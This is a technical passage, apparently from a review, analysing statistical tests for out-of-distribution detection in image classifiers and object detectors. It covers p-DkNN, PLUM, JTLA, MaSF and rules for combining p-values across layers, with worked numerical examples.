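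Some of the extra rejections are ID inputs that the network misclassifies. For example, an ordinary 4 that the network classifies as a 9 may be very unusual for a 9. Rejecting the predicted-class null therefore means that the input is either misclassified or OOD, and we can't tell which from the p-value.

Proposition 2 bounds the false rejection rate by splitting ID inputs into those that the network labels correctly and those that it doesn't. For a correctly labelled input, the predicted class is the true class, so the test rejects with probability at most α. For a misclassified input, nothing rules out rejection every time. Together,

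false rejection rate ≤ α × accuracy + (1 − accuracy)

With α = 0.05 and 95% accuracy, the bound is 0.0475 + 0.05 = 9.75%. Lowering α reduces only the first term, so getting the bound down to 5% would require α = 0, and the test would then never reject anything. At 99% accuracy, α = 0.04 is enough to bring the bound below 5%.

The proof has a gap, because a p-value that is valid over all images of a class need not be valid over the correctly classified ones. In the worst case, the 5% of ID inputs whose true class has a small p-value are all correctly classified, and the test also rejects all the misclassified inputs, which are another 5%. The bound that always holds is α plus the error rate, or 10% here. The difference is small, and misclassified digits tend to look odd, so the missing assumption is probably harmless in practice.

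Haroush and colleagues call the 9.75% the type I error of the predicted-class test, but it also counts misclassified inputs. When a 4 is labelled as a 9, the null hypothesis that it comes from class 9 is false, so rejecting that hypothesis is correct. The true type I error covers only correctly labelled inputs and is at most α divided by the accuracy, or about 5.3%. The rest of the 9.75% bound comes from abstentions that prevent a wrong label, which most users would welcome.

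Someone who needs to keep false rejections at 5% can score the calibration images with their predicted labels instead of their true ones. The score then depends only on the image, so the ordinary rank argument applies whatever the network's accuracy. The resulting p-value tests whether the input is ID, not whether it belongs to the predicted class. In their benchmark, Haroush and colleagues similarly set the cut-off so that 95% of ID images pass, which they note makes the adjustment for accuracy unnecessary.

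### Making abstention the default

Under the any-class and predicted-class nulls, the classifier answers when the evidence is weak. If the calibration set is too small for any p-value to reach α, it answers on every input. Dziedzic and colleagues consider this the wrong default for safety-critical uses. Under the no-class null, a classifier with such a small calibration set abstains on every input.

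p-DkNN doesn't test the no-class null directly. Its t-tests compare an input's distances to different classes, and their null hypothesis is that one class is no closer than another. A small p-value therefore shows that a class is closer than its rivals, which an input can satisfy while being far from all of them. A letter far out beyond the 8s is an example. To catch such inputs, Dziedzic and colleagues add a check that is not a significance test. It rejects an input that lies too far from the convex hull of the predicted class, the smallest convex region that contains all of that class's reference representations.

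In an experiment with three clusters of points in the plane, p-DkNN abstained on every point in a group far beyond one of the clusters, always because of the hull check. It also abstained on every point in a group between clusters, 53% of the time because the p-values were inconclusive and 47% of the time because of the hull check. When it rejected ordinary ID points, the cause was always inconclusive p-values.

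The hull check matters for interpreting the error rates. Dziedzic and colleagues define a type I error as accepting an OOD input, whereas a type I error in their t-tests is finding that one class is closer when it isn't. The two errors coincide only for OOD inputs that have no closest class. The distant letter is closest to class 8, so when the t-test gives that result it is not an error, and the test's significance level doesn't limit how often the classifier accepts such letters.

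### Four hard cases

The differences between the nulls matter most for inputs that are neither typical digits nor obviously foreign. In this table, "false" means the input violates the null hypothesis. For the no-class null, a class is close enough if the input lies near it and clearly nearer to it than to any other class.

| Input | Any-class null | Predicted-class null | No-class null | Is abstaining wanted? |
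|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blurred digit between a 4 and a 9 | True | True if the label is right | True | Usually |
| A 7 in a new typeface | False | False | False if the 7s are clearly closest | Only if the label is likely to be wrong |
| A letter O read as a zero | False | False | False | Yes |
| A correctly labelled image from a new camera | False | False | False if the right class is clearly closest | No |

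The blurred digit is ID if the training data contain similar ones, so an any-class test should let it pass even though its label is very uncertain. Papernot and McDaniel note that a network can be split between two labels either because the input is ambiguous or because it resembles nothing in the training data. Only the second is evidence that the input is OOD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that uncertainty separates the two cases poorly. When they used the network's uncertainty to tell ImageNet photographs to which several labels apply from OOD photographs, the AUROC was only around 0.6.

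The new typeface and the new camera change the distribution of the images but not their correct labels. A powerful test of the any-class null will reject these images, and this is correct because the null is false for them. Li and colleagues argue that in such cases users often want the classifier to cope with the change instead of flagging it, for example when a hospital's images come from another hospital's machine. The predicted-class null doesn't help, because an image can violate it even when its label is correct. A typed 7 labelled 7 violates it because the reference 7s are handwritten. Of the three, the no-class null comes closest to what the user wants in these two cases, since it requires a clear nearest class rather than a perfect match.

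Whichever null is tested, the result for the letter O is hard to use. The any-class and predicted-class nulls are false, as they should be, but a handwritten O can be identical to a handwritten zero, and then no test based on the image has any power to reject them. The no-class null is also false, so p-DkNN should label the letter as a zero. Only context, such as knowing that the character comes from a name, could prevent this.

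The problem also arises in less extreme forms, when the network discards a visible difference. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Nothing in its training required it to tell dogs from cats, and a detector based on distances in its penultimate layer had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance. They conclude that distance in a network's features measures something other than whether an input is OOD. This is a strong reason not to assume that such tests have power, but it doesn't affect their validity.

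### Choosing what to condition on

The class-conditional p-values above compare an input with a subset of the calibration data. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, apply the same idea to object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in an image and label each one. Their null hypothesis is that a box covers an object of a known class. This is the any-class null for a single box, but known objects' typical scores vary with the size of the box and with whether the edge of the image cuts it off.

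An invented example illustrates the problem. Known objects have an average distance of 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones, and unknown objects lie 2 units further out in both. A single cut-off must be about 11.3 to let 95% of the known objects pass. It rejects 10% of the known objects in small boxes but almost no objects, known or unknown, in large ones. Using a separate cut-off for each size lowers the share of unknown objects that pass from 62% to 36%.

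PLUM divides boxes into eight groups by size and contact with the image border, and ranks each box only among known objects in its own group. If the box is exchangeable with those objects, the rank argument limits the false rejection rate to α in every group. PLUM doesn't need a maximum over groups because a box's size and position are known, whereas MaSF needs one over classes because the true class is hidden.

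Lee and colleagues tested a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, on everyday photographs (PASCAL-VOC) and driving scenes (BDD100K), with unknown objects from two other photo collections. At a nominal level of 5%, they measured false rejections separately for each group:

| Dataset | Reference boxes | False rejections, lowest to highest group | Unknown objects that pass at 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
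| PASCAL-VOC | All boxes together | 0.05% to 20.1% | 80.2% |
| PASCAL-VOC | Same group (PLUM) | 0.8% to 7.5% | 36.7% |
| BDD100K | All boxes together | 0.0% to 36.6% | 38.8% |
| BDD100K | Same group (PLUM) | 2.6% to 5.8% | 19.1% |

Conditioning on size alone was not enough for the driving scenes, where one group still had a false rejection rate of 36.2%.

PLUM takes its reference boxes from the detector's training images, so exchangeability is not guaranteed. On validation images, Lee and colleagues estimate that the false rejection rate in any group exceeds its nominal level by at most 5.2 percentage points, compared with up to 49 points when all boxes share one reference set. Dividing the boxes into groups also leaves two groups in the driving data with only 68 and 97 reference boxes, too few for a test at α = 0.01 to reject anything.

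A test that conditions on a property also can't use that property as evidence. With a different detector, Deformable DETR, only 2.7% of known objects in the driving scenes touched the image border, compared with about a third of the unknown ones. Ranking all boxes together made use of this difference and reached an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.944 for PLUM. PLUM's lower score is a real loss only if unknown objects would also cluster at the border in actual use. The known and unknown objects in this benchmark come from different photo collections, so the pattern may just reflect how people took the pictures.

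The choice of photo collection raises the new-camera problem again. A known object in an unfamiliar style of photograph satisfies Lee and colleagues' null hypothesis, so the test should not reject it. The source of an image isn't available to the detector, so they can't condition on it, and the score itself must not depend on it. To check whether it does, they replaced the known objects from PASCAL-VOC with objects of the same classes from the collection that supplied the unknown ones. PLUM's AUROC changed by 0.6 percentage points, while that of SAFE, an earlier detector with a small trained network, fell by 28.4. PLUM's score still depends somewhat on the source. When the unknown objects came from the other collection, OpenImages, the score separated even empty patches of background from those in PASCAL-VOC, with an AUROC of 0.735.

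## p-DkNN: testing whether one class is closer

p-DkNN runs t-tests on the distances from an input to its nearest neighbours. A t-test compares the means of two groups of numbers and gives a small p-value when the gap between them is large relative to the spread within each group. In p-DkNN, each group holds the input's distances to reference images of one class. If the 7s near an input are significantly closer to it than the 1s and the 9s, p-DkNN labels it a 7. If no class stands out, it abstains.

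### The algorithm

Dziedzic and colleagues leave the trained network as it is and replace only the prediction step. They set aside a validation set of labelled ID images that the network did not train on, and they record its representations at every layer. For a new input, the full algorithm has seven steps:

1. At each layer, measure the Euclidean distance from the input's representation to that of every validation image. Keep the k smallest distances and their labels.
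2. Group these distances by class and run a Welch analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests whether all the classes have the same mean distance. If its p-value is not below α, enter that p-value for every pair of classes at this layer and skip step 3.
3. Otherwise, run two one-sided t-tests for each pair of classes, one for whether A is closer than B and one for the reverse. Record each p-value along with an effect size, which is the gap between the two means divided by the standard deviation of the distances to the supposedly closer class.
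4. Correct the p-values from all layers together for multiple testing, using a two-stage version of false discovery rate (FDR) control.
5. For each pair, average the p-values over the layers and double the result, which allows for dependence between layers. Then average over each class's rivals and double again, to get one p-value per class. Average the effect sizes in the same way, without doubling.
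6. If the smallest class p-value is below α, pick the class with the largest effect size. Otherwise, abstain.
7. Measure how far the input lies from the convex hull of the chosen class. Return the label if the distance is at most a preset limit γ. Otherwise, abstain.

The label comes from the effect sizes because several classes can have significant p-values at once. A 4 that looks a little like a 9 may be significantly closer to both classes than to the other eight.

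The ANOVA, the correction and the separate validation set all help stop p-DkNN from answering too readily, but together they can be too strict. On MNIST, a stringent variant abstained on 10% of the digits, even though the network labels about 99% of them correctly. Dziedzic and colleagues therefore used simplified versions on the image datasets.

They also tried testing each class against all the others pooled together, but this performed worse. Suppose an input has equally many neighbours from five classes, with a mean distance of 1.1 for both A and B and 5 for the other three. The classes other than A have a pooled mean distance of about 4, so A looks close. B looks just as close for the same reason, and only comparing A with B directly shows that they are tied.

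### A worked example

Take one layer with k = 6, where an input's nearest neighbours are three images of class A at distances 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and three of class B at 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, uses the statistic

t = (mean_B − mean_A) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)

where s is a group's standard deviation and n its size. The means are 1.1 and 2.1 and both standard deviations are 0.1, so

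t = 1.0 / √(0.01/3 + 0.01/3) ≈ 12.2

With 4 degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.00013 for "A is closer than B" and 0.99987 for the reverse test. The effect size is 10 for A and −10 for B. With two classes, the ANOVA is equivalent to a two-sided t-test, so its p-value is 0.00026 and the layer passes step 2.

If the network has a second layer with the same distances, the correction leaves A's p-values at about 0.00013. Doubling twice gives 0.0005, far below α = 0.05, so p-DkNN picks A.

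Now suppose the second layer separates the classes less clearly, with distances of 3.0, 3.4 and 3.8 to class A and 3.6, 4.0 and 4.4 to class B. The ANOVA p-value there is 0.14, so step 2 uses 0.14 for both directions. Averaging the p-values over the two layers and doubling the result also gives about 0.14. Doubling again for the single rival gives 0.28, and p-DkNN abstains even though A is closer at both layers.

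### Separation is not nearness

If we add 100 to every distance in the first layer of the example, the distances to A become 101.0, 101.1 and 101.2, and those to B become 102.0, 102.1 and 102.2. The gap between the means is still 1.0 and the standard deviations are still 0.1, so t, the p-value and the effect size don't change. Something like this happens when an input moves 100 units directly away from both classes but is still closer to A. Multiplying every distance by 100 doesn't change t either.

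The p-value therefore measures how well the distances separate the classes, and gives no information about whether the input is near any of them. The t-test treats the input as fixed and the reference images as a random sample, so a small p-value means only that A would probably still be closer with a new sample of reference images.

The hull check supplies the missing information by measuring an input's distance from a class's convex hull, which is its distance to the closest weighted average of that class's reference representations. Adding 100 to the distances would put the input far outside the hull.

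A cut-off on the distance to the k-th neighbour, as in the method of Sun and colleagues, would be simpler than a hull check, since p-DkNN already computes that distance. It would also catch some inputs that the hull check misses. If the 7s form two clumps, one with a crossbar and one without, their hull includes the empty space between the clumps. An input there passes the hull check but can be far from every 7.

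The limit γ comes with no error rate. To add an error rate, one could measure the distance from each held-out digit to the hull of its predicted class and rank a new input's distance among these, which would give an ordinary conformal p-value.

### The Gaussian experiment

In the three-cluster experiment mentioned earlier, Dziedzic and colleagues tested the full algorithm on synthetic data, which let them control how each group of OOD inputs differed from the training data. They drew 1,000 points from each of three clusters in the plane, centred at (3, 3), (13, 3) and (5, 7), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. They then trained a small network with a two-dimensional hidden layer and three outputs, which reached 98.8% accuracy.

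Besides new points from the same clusters, they generated three test groups:

- **Far group:** points around (23, 3), which is 10 units beyond the centre of the nearest cluster.
- **Middle group:** a tight group around (8, 3), which is exactly 5 units from all three centres.
- **Overlap group:** points around (4, 5), halfway between two neighbouring clusters. Some fall in the ambiguous region between the clusters and some inside a cluster, and the target is to accept about half.

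They set each method to accept 96.5% of the ID points and measured the share of each test group that it accepted:

| Method | Accuracy on accepted ID points | Far group (target 0%) | Middle group (target 0%) | Overlap group (target 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 99.7% | 100% | 91.5% | 49.6% |
| DkNN | 99.6% | 100% | 99.9% | 75.1% |
| JTLA | 99.1% | 97.5% | 87.1% | 66.7% |
| Trust Score | Not reported | 4.0% | 0.5% | 53.3% |
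| p-DkNN | 99.7% | 0% | 0% | 49.8% |

p-DkNN has the best result in every column, tying with softmax confidence on accuracy. But the reasons for its rejections change how we should read the table. The hull check caused every rejection in the far group. It runs only after a significant p-value, so the t-tests alone would have accepted all of these points, just as DkNN did. In the middle group, the p-values were inconclusive for 53% of the points, mostly those near its centre, and the hull check rejected the other 47%. Without the hull check, p-DkNN would therefore have accepted 47% of the middle group. Its ID coverage would still have been 96.5%, because all its rejections of ID points came from inconclusive p-values.

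The t-tests reduce false acceptances in the middle group from 91.5% for softmax confidence to 47%. However, the hull check might have been enough without them, because points near the centre of the gap are probably at least as far from the hulls as the outer points it rejected. The t-tests also account for all of p-DkNN's rejections in the overlap group, where the difficulty is ambiguity, but softmax confidence performs equally well there.

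Trust Score, which Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2018, rejects nearly all of the far and middle groups without a hull. It divides the distance to the nearest other class by the distance to the predicted class. A ratio, unlike a difference, changes when all the distances grow by the same amount. In the worked example, adding 100 to both mean distances lowers the ratio from 2.1/1.1 = 1.9 to 102.1/101.1 = 1.01. A distant input therefore scores close to 1, and the classifier rejects it.

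The hull check is also easiest in two dimensions, where the hull of 1,000 points contains almost every new point from the same cluster. In a layer with thousands of activations, almost every new digit falls outside the hull of any realistic number of reference digits, so the result of the check depends almost entirely on γ. Dziedzic and colleagues report results for the hull check only in the Gaussian experiment. The simplified versions they ran on images leave it out.

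### How selecting neighbours affects the t-test

Dziedzic and colleagues describe their p-values as "proper" and their tests as "proven off-the-shelf". A standard t-test assumes two independent random samples from normal distributions. p-DkNN instead keeps only the k smallest distances, so each group contains only the nearest members of its class, and all the distances fall below a common cut-off.

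Selection of this kind can make a p-value invalid. *Quantifying Statistical Significance of Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection via Selective Inference* (Niihori, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a different test, which compares an image with a representative of its k nearest neighbours. The null hypothesis is that the two differ only by Gaussian noise. The naive p-value is calculated as if the neighbours had been chosen in advance. For one patch of a normal photograph of a capsule, it was 0.045, which would be a false alarm at α = 0.05. The paper's slides report that naive p-values are often too small because the naive method uses the same data to select and to test.

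The remedy is selective inference, which compares the statistic only with outcomes in which the search would have selected the same neighbours. This raised the normal patch's p-value to 0.394, while a defective patch stayed significant at 0.011. In the paper's simulations, the selective test kept false alarms to 5%, unlike the naive test. It still assumes Gaussian noise.

The size of this bias does not carry over to p-DkNN, which compares two groups of neighbours with each other. Its search does not use the labels, so it favours neither class in advance. If A and B have the same distribution of distances from the input, the labels of the k nearest neighbours are in random order, and the selection alone will rarely make one class look significantly closer.

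The selection matters more when the two distributions differ. Suppose the distances to classes A and B are both normally distributed with a mean of 10, but the standard deviation is 3 for A and 1 for B. If the cut-off is 7, the selected neighbours from A have a mean distance of about 5.4 and the few from B about 6.7. With enough neighbours from each class, the t-test will indicate that A is closer, although the classes have the same mean distance overall.

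This is partly what Dziedzic and colleagues want. Their appendix describes an input on a wide manifold of class A, surrounded by a circle of class B. We can picture A as a rod 20 units long and B as a hoop of radius 4 around the rod's midpoint, where the input lies. The mean distance to A is 5 and the mean distance to B is 4, yet the input plainly belongs with A. Looking only at the nearest neighbours fixes this. But the null hypothesis is then about the mean distance to nearby members of each class, and what counts as nearby depends on k and the size of the validation set.

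Because of the common cut-off, the t-test can also miss a large difference in how many neighbours each class has. Suppose 90 of an input's 100 neighbours are 7s and 10 are 1s, spread evenly through the same region. Both sets of distances then have the same distribution below the cut-off, so the t-test would not tend to favour the 7s. DkNN would treat the larger number of 7s as evidence for that class, but p-DkNN uses the counts only as sample sizes, which affect how precisely it can estimate each mean.

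The other assumptions are less of a concern. For a fixed input and randomly drawn reference images, the distances are close to independent within a layer, even after selection. In a high-dimensional space, most of them lie just below the cut-off, so they are not normally distributed. This lack of normality matters little with 50 neighbours per class but can matter a lot with three or four.

A different problem is that a valid t-test detects any difference in the means, however small, once the sample is large enough. Suppose the mean distances are 1.10 and 1.12, with standard deviations of 0.1. With 50 neighbours per class, t is 1 and the p-value is about 0.16. With 1,000 per class, t is 4.5 and the p-value is about 0.000004, although the effect size is still 0.2 and the input is just as ambiguous. A given α can therefore be strict at one k and lenient at another.

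### When only one class is nearby

The t-test works worst on the clearest inputs. If all 100 neighbours of a 7 are 7s, there is no second group to compare them with. If 99 are 7s and one is a 1, the second group has only one member, so its standard deviation is undefined. The main algorithm doesn't cover these cases, but the appendix describes two approaches.

One approach drops any class that is missing from a layer or has fewer than 10% of the neighbours there. With this rule, 99.6% of MNIST test digits got a p-value of exactly 0, and the classifier rejected only the other 0.4%. But 56% of notMNIST letters also got a p-value of 0, so the classifier cannot reject them at any significance level. As in DkNN, a letter whose neighbours are all 8s gets the strongest possible score even if those 8s are far away.

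The other approach fills in the missing comparisons with 0 when only one of the two classes is present at a layer and with 1 when both are absent. Dziedzic and colleagues could then use α = 0.05 to reject 5% of digits (the appendix says "acceptance rate", evidently a slip). With this approach, about 33% of OOD inputs passed, compared with about 19% for another version, which they apparently kept.

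The values 0 and 1 come from a convention here, not from a test. A p-value of 0 would mean that the observed result is impossible under the null hypothesis, and a finite set of neighbours is not enough to establish that. The result for clear digits, which make up most of MNIST, therefore depends heavily on the convention.

### Many comparisons, one decision

With ten classes, there are 45 pairs and 90 one-sided tests at each layer. Even if an input is equally close to every class, some of these tests will probably have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The FDR correction guards against mistaking these chance results for evidence that one class is closer, which matters because step 6 uses only the smallest class p-value.

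If an input is equally close to every class, all the null hypotheses are true, so every rejection is wrong and the FDR equals the probability of making any rejection. A doubled average can fall below α only if at least one corrected p-value does. Therefore, if the correction controls the FDR at α, p-DkNN accepts such an input with probability at most α.

An input midway between a 4 and a 9 can have much less protection. Suppose these two classes are the closest, every other pair of classes is clearly separated, and the test of 4 against 9 has a p-value of 0.04 by chance. The first stage of the correction rejects the 44 clear comparisons and estimates that the remaining 46 null hypotheses are true. The second stage uses this estimate and raises 0.04 only to 0.041. FDR control tolerates a few wrong rejections among many correct ones, but here only the doubtful comparison matters. Since p-DkNN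 tests both directions, the tied pair in this example has about a 10% chance of producing a "closer" class at α = 0.05.

The corrected values are also specific to the chosen α, according to the documentation of statsmodels, a Python library for statistics, so changing α means repeating the correction. Another statsmodels page, *Multiple Testing and P-Value Correction*, labels the method "non-negative", meaning that it is for p-values that don't tend to move in opposite directions. The two p-values of a pair do move in opposite directions, since they add up to 1. This is harmless in itself, because running the basic one-stage procedure on both directions gives the same decisions as running it on one two-sided test per pair. But p-values from comparisons that share a class can also move in opposite directions, and the standard proofs do not cover that case.

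Averaging over rivals creates a more serious problem. To justify the label A, the classifier needs evidence that A is closer than every rival, but the average can be small when A is much closer than most of them. Suppose the comparison with one rival, B, gives a p-value of 1, the largest possible, and every other comparison gives a p-value near 0. With ten classes, the class p-value for A is about 2 × 1/9 = 0.22, which is too large for p-DkNN to accept the input as A. With the 43 traffic-sign classes of GTSRB, it is about 2 × 1/42 = 0.048, which is below 0.05, so a single close rival cannot prevent acceptance.

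Taking the largest p-value over A's rivals would fix this without any doubling. The largest p-value is never below the one against a rival that is at least as close as A, so the argument for MaSF's maximum over classes applies here too. But when two candidate labels are tied, either could still pass by chance, so the error would remain about 2α.

The separate validation set can't make the test statistics independent across layers, because every layer processes the same input and the same reference images. Dziedzic and colleagues claim that it does, but elsewhere in the paper they expect strong dependence between layers and choose their averaging method for that reason.

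p-DkNN's smallest class p-value is thus better treated as a score than as an error probability. It is usually larger the less clearly any class stands out, so it can serve as a nonconformity score. Ranking it among the values for held-out digits would give a valid limit on false rejections, whatever the faults of the t-tests. Dziedzic and colleagues do something similar when they compare methods on images. They choose p-DkNN's cut-off by the share of ID images that pass, and the four cut-offs range from 0.0019 to 0.15. Recalibrating the score in this way does not help with the distant letter, which can have as small a p-value as the clearest 8.

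## Combining evidence from many layers

p-DkNN averages its p-values over the layers and doubles the result. Other methods multiply the p-values or concentrate on the smallest ones. The choice affects how often a classifier rejects ID inputs and which kinds of OOD input it can detect.

Using several layers helps because OOD inputs can be unusual in different ways. Early layers respond to edges and colours, which are ordinary in an image of a bus, so a network trained on cars and lorries may only distinguish the bus in its late layers. Random noise is already unusual in the early layers. Haroush and colleagues tested one CIFAR-100 network on Gaussian noise images, with the cut-off set for 5% false rejections. MaSF detected all of the noise images, while softmax confidence detected none.

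P-values from different layers are hard to combine because they are dependent, even for ID inputs. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so a smudged 7 that looks odd at one layer will probably look odd at the next. Haroush and colleagues found strong correlations between successive layers, especially near the end of the network. The correlations fade quickly with distance in a ResNet, but even distant layers are correlated in a DenseNet, which passes the outputs of earlier layers directly to later ones.

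### Four rules and what they assume

Suppose m layers give p-values q_1, …, q_m, each valid on its own. Write q_(i) for the i-th smallest of them. There are four common ways to combine them:

| Rule | Combined p-value | Dependence allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | m × q_(1) | Any |
| Simes | The smallest of m × q_(i) / i, over all i | None, or certain kinds of positive dependence |
| Fisher | P(χ² ≥ −2(ln q_1 + … + ln q_m)), with 2m degrees of freedom | None |
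| Twice the mean | 2(q_1 + … + q_m) / m | Any |

Here χ² is a chi-squared variable, the sum of the squares of 2m independent standard normal variables. Fisher's statistic has exactly this distribution if the p-values are independent and uniform.

For example, suppose four layers have p-values of 0.01, 0.04, 0.20 and 0.50. Bonferroni gives 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. Simes takes the smallest of 0.04, 0.08, 0.27 and 0.50, which is also 0.04. Fisher's statistic is 20.3, and its p-value with 8 degrees of freedom is about 0.009. Twice the mean is 2 × 0.1875 = 0.375. At α = 0.05, the classifier abstains under the first three rules and answers under the last.

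Other sets of p-values bring out the differences:

| Layer p-values | Bonferroni | Simes | Fisher | Twice the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.04, 0.20, 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.009 | 0.375 |
| 0.03 at all four layers | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.0005 | 0.06 |
| 0.001 at one layer, 0.5 at nine | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 at all ten layers | 1 | 0.10 | 0.0008 | 0.20 |

The last two rows illustrate the trade-off in power. Bonferroni and Simes work well when the evidence is concentrated in one layer, and Fisher works well when many layers each contribute a little. Adding uninformative layers hurts all four rules. The one unusual layer in the third row would have a p-value of 0.001 alone.

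The second row shows how dependence between layers can distort the result. If the four layers are exact copies, they provide only one independent p-value, 0.03, but Fisher's method counts it four times. Fisher's combined p-value is then below 0.05 whenever the shared p-value is below 0.144, so a nominal 5% test rejects 14% of ID inputs. Real layers are not exact copies, so the error would usually be smaller, but it depends on the network and has no simple formula.

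Bonferroni is valid under any dependence between layers. With m layers, each p-value is at or below α/m with probability at most α/m, so the probability that at least one p-value is that small is at most the sum, α. The Simes p-value is never larger than the Bonferroni p-value, because Simes takes the smallest of m candidates and the first is the Bonferroni p-value. To be valid under any dependence, the Simes p-value must be multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 2.1 for four layers and 4.1 for 35.

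The rule of doubling the mean p-value comes from 2020 work by Vladimir Vovk and Ruodu Wang. The factor of 2 is necessary because the mean of valid p-values may not be a valid p-value. For example, suppose that q_1 is uniform, and that q_2 equals α − q_1 when q_1 is at most α and equals q_1 otherwise. Both are valid p-values, but their mean is α/2 whenever q_1 is at most α. The mean is therefore at or below α/2 with probability α, which is twice the maximum for a valid p-value.

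Multiplying the mean p-value by 2 is also enough to make it valid. To see why, let f(q) = 2 − 2q/α for q up to α, and 0 above it. If q is a valid p-value, the expected value of f(q) is at most α. Because f is convex, its value at the mean p-value is at most the mean of its values at the separate p-values, so the expected value of f at the mean is also at most α. Since f is non-negative, Markov's inequality implies that f reaches 1 at the mean with probability at most α. Whenever the mean is at or below α/2, f is at least 1, so twice the mean is at or below α with probability at most α, as a valid p-value requires.

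The drawback of this safety is that a single layer with a p-value near 0 cannot make twice the mean small if the other layers look ordinary. The rule suits OOD inputs that look strange throughout the network, but Fisher's method has far more power against those if one can account for the dependence between layers.

### JTLA: testing the neighbours' labels

JTLA uses Fisher's rule to combine tests on the labels of an input's neighbours. It counts how many neighbours belong to each class and tests whether that mixture is normal for the layer, while DkNN only counts how many neighbours disagree with a candidate label.

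Suppose the network classifies an input as an 8. At each layer, JTLA finds its k nearest neighbours in a labelled reference set and counts the number k_j in each class j. It compares these counts with π_j, the share of neighbours from class j that ID inputs classified as 8 typically have at this layer. The statistic is

T = Σ_j k_j ln(k_j / (k π_j))

where classes with no neighbours contribute 0. This is the log-likelihood ratio for a multinomial distribution, which describes k independent draws from a fixed set of classes. T is 0 when the counts match the typical shares exactly, and it grows as they diverge. Raghuram and colleagues add a small prior count to each class when they estimate the shares, since a share of 0 could make T infinite.

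In an invented example with k = 10, the neighbours at a late layer are typically 90% 8s, 5% 3s and 5% 6s. An input whose neighbours are nine 8s and one 3 has T = 0.7, while one with four 8s, three 3s and three 6s has T = 7.5. At an early layer, the typical shares might be 60%, 20% and 20%. An input whose ten neighbours there are all 8s has T = 5.1, because its neighbours agree more than usual. DkNN would give the same neighbours its best possible score.

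JTLA can therefore detect some inputs whose neighbours agree unusually well, but only at layers where ID inputs have mixed neighbours. At the late layer in the example, ten neighbours labelled 8 give an unremarkable T = 1.1. T also doesn't depend on distance, which helps explain why JTLA accepted 97.5% of the far group in the Gaussian experiment.

JTLA then converts T into a p-value, the share of ID inputs with the same predicted label whose T at that layer is at least as large. It estimates this share directly from data, so it doesn't matter that the multinomial model is only approximate. Raghuram and colleagues average the estimate over 100 random resamples of the data to make it more stable.

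The method also computes a value for every pair of layers, which is the share of ID inputs whose T is at least as large as the test input's at both layers. The CIFAR-10 network has eight representations, counting the input itself, which gives 8 single-layer values and 28 pair values. The pair values are meant to capture joint behaviour, but they are not valid p-values. If two layers were independent, their pair value would be the product of two uniform numbers and would be at or below 0.05 about 20% of the time, while a valid p-value is that low at most 5% of the time. A pair value is uniform only when the two layers always rank inputs in the same order.

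Finally, JTLA multiplies all these values and uses the negative logarithm of the product as its score. The paper calls the product an aggregate p-value but omits Fisher's chi-squared conversion. In the four-layer example, the product is 0.00004 and Fisher's p-value is 0.009.

### Does JTLA need a valid p-value?

Haroush and colleagues object that JTLA's final output is not a valid p-value because the method ignores the dependence between the values it combines. They are right, and the output is also invalid because the method includes the pair values and does not convert the product to a p-value. Anyone who treats the product as a p-value and rejects inputs when it is below 0.05 will reject far too many ID inputs.

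JTLA instead computes the score for a set of ID inputs and chooses the cut-off that would reject a share α of them. The cut-off therefore already reflects the dependence, and replacing the product with any increasing function of it would leave every decision unchanged. But in the paper's formula, the inputs that determine the cut-off also supply the neighbours and the reference distributions. New ID inputs may look more unusual than these, which would raise the false rejection rate. Setting the cut-off on separate held-out inputs would solve this problem.

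Haroush and colleagues also object that nearest-neighbour searches work poorly on long representations. JTLA reduces this problem by projecting the representations onto fewer dimensions, using a method designed to preserve neighbourhoods. For its MNIST network, this shrinks the output of the first convolutional layer from 21,632 numbers to 53.

Raghuram and colleagues compared several versions of JTLA, though only on images altered to fool the network, so the results may not carry over to ordinary OOD inputs. They measured average precision, which summarises how well the score ranks altered images above normal ones:

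| Version | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| All layers and pairs, Fisher | 0.738 | 0.771 |
| All layers without pairs, Fisher | 0.739 | 0.773 |
| All layers and pairs, harmonic mean | 0.730 | 0.761 |
| Joint test on all layers | 0.716 | 0.744 |
| Last layer only | 0.635 | 0.740 |

The layer pairs do not improve the results here, and they make the computation grow with the square of the number of layers. The harmonic mean is designed for dependent p-values, but it performs slightly worse than Fisher's method. Using all layers helps a lot on SVHN and less on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the last layer alone does as well as all layers against a different attack that targets the last layer directly.

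The joint test treats the values of T from all layers as one vector, rather than combining p-values, and measures how far this vector lies from its neighbours among the vectors of ID inputs. It can therefore detect an unusual combination of values even if no single layer's value is unusual. Raghuram and colleagues suspect that it performs worse because it needs more data than the 500 to 5,000 examples per class they had.

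### MaSF step by step

MaSF also combines layers with Fisher's rule, but it doesn't search for neighbours. A convolutional layer consists of channels, each of which applies one learned filter across the image and outputs a grid of responses. To obtain a p-value for class c, MaSF does the following:

1. Reduce each channel's grid to its largest value.
2. Compare this maximum with the maxima for training images of class c, and compute a two-sided p-value, since both unusually strong and unusually weak responses count as evidence.
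3. Combine the p-values of all the channels in a layer with Simes.
4. Combine the resulting layer values with Fisher's statistic, −2 times the sum of their logarithms.
5. Rank this statistic among those of held-out images of class c, which gives the final p-value.

Max-Simes-Fisher is named after the reductions in steps 1, 3 and 4. The printed algorithm takes a maximum in the Simes step, but this is evidently a mistake, since the paper's definition uses a minimum.

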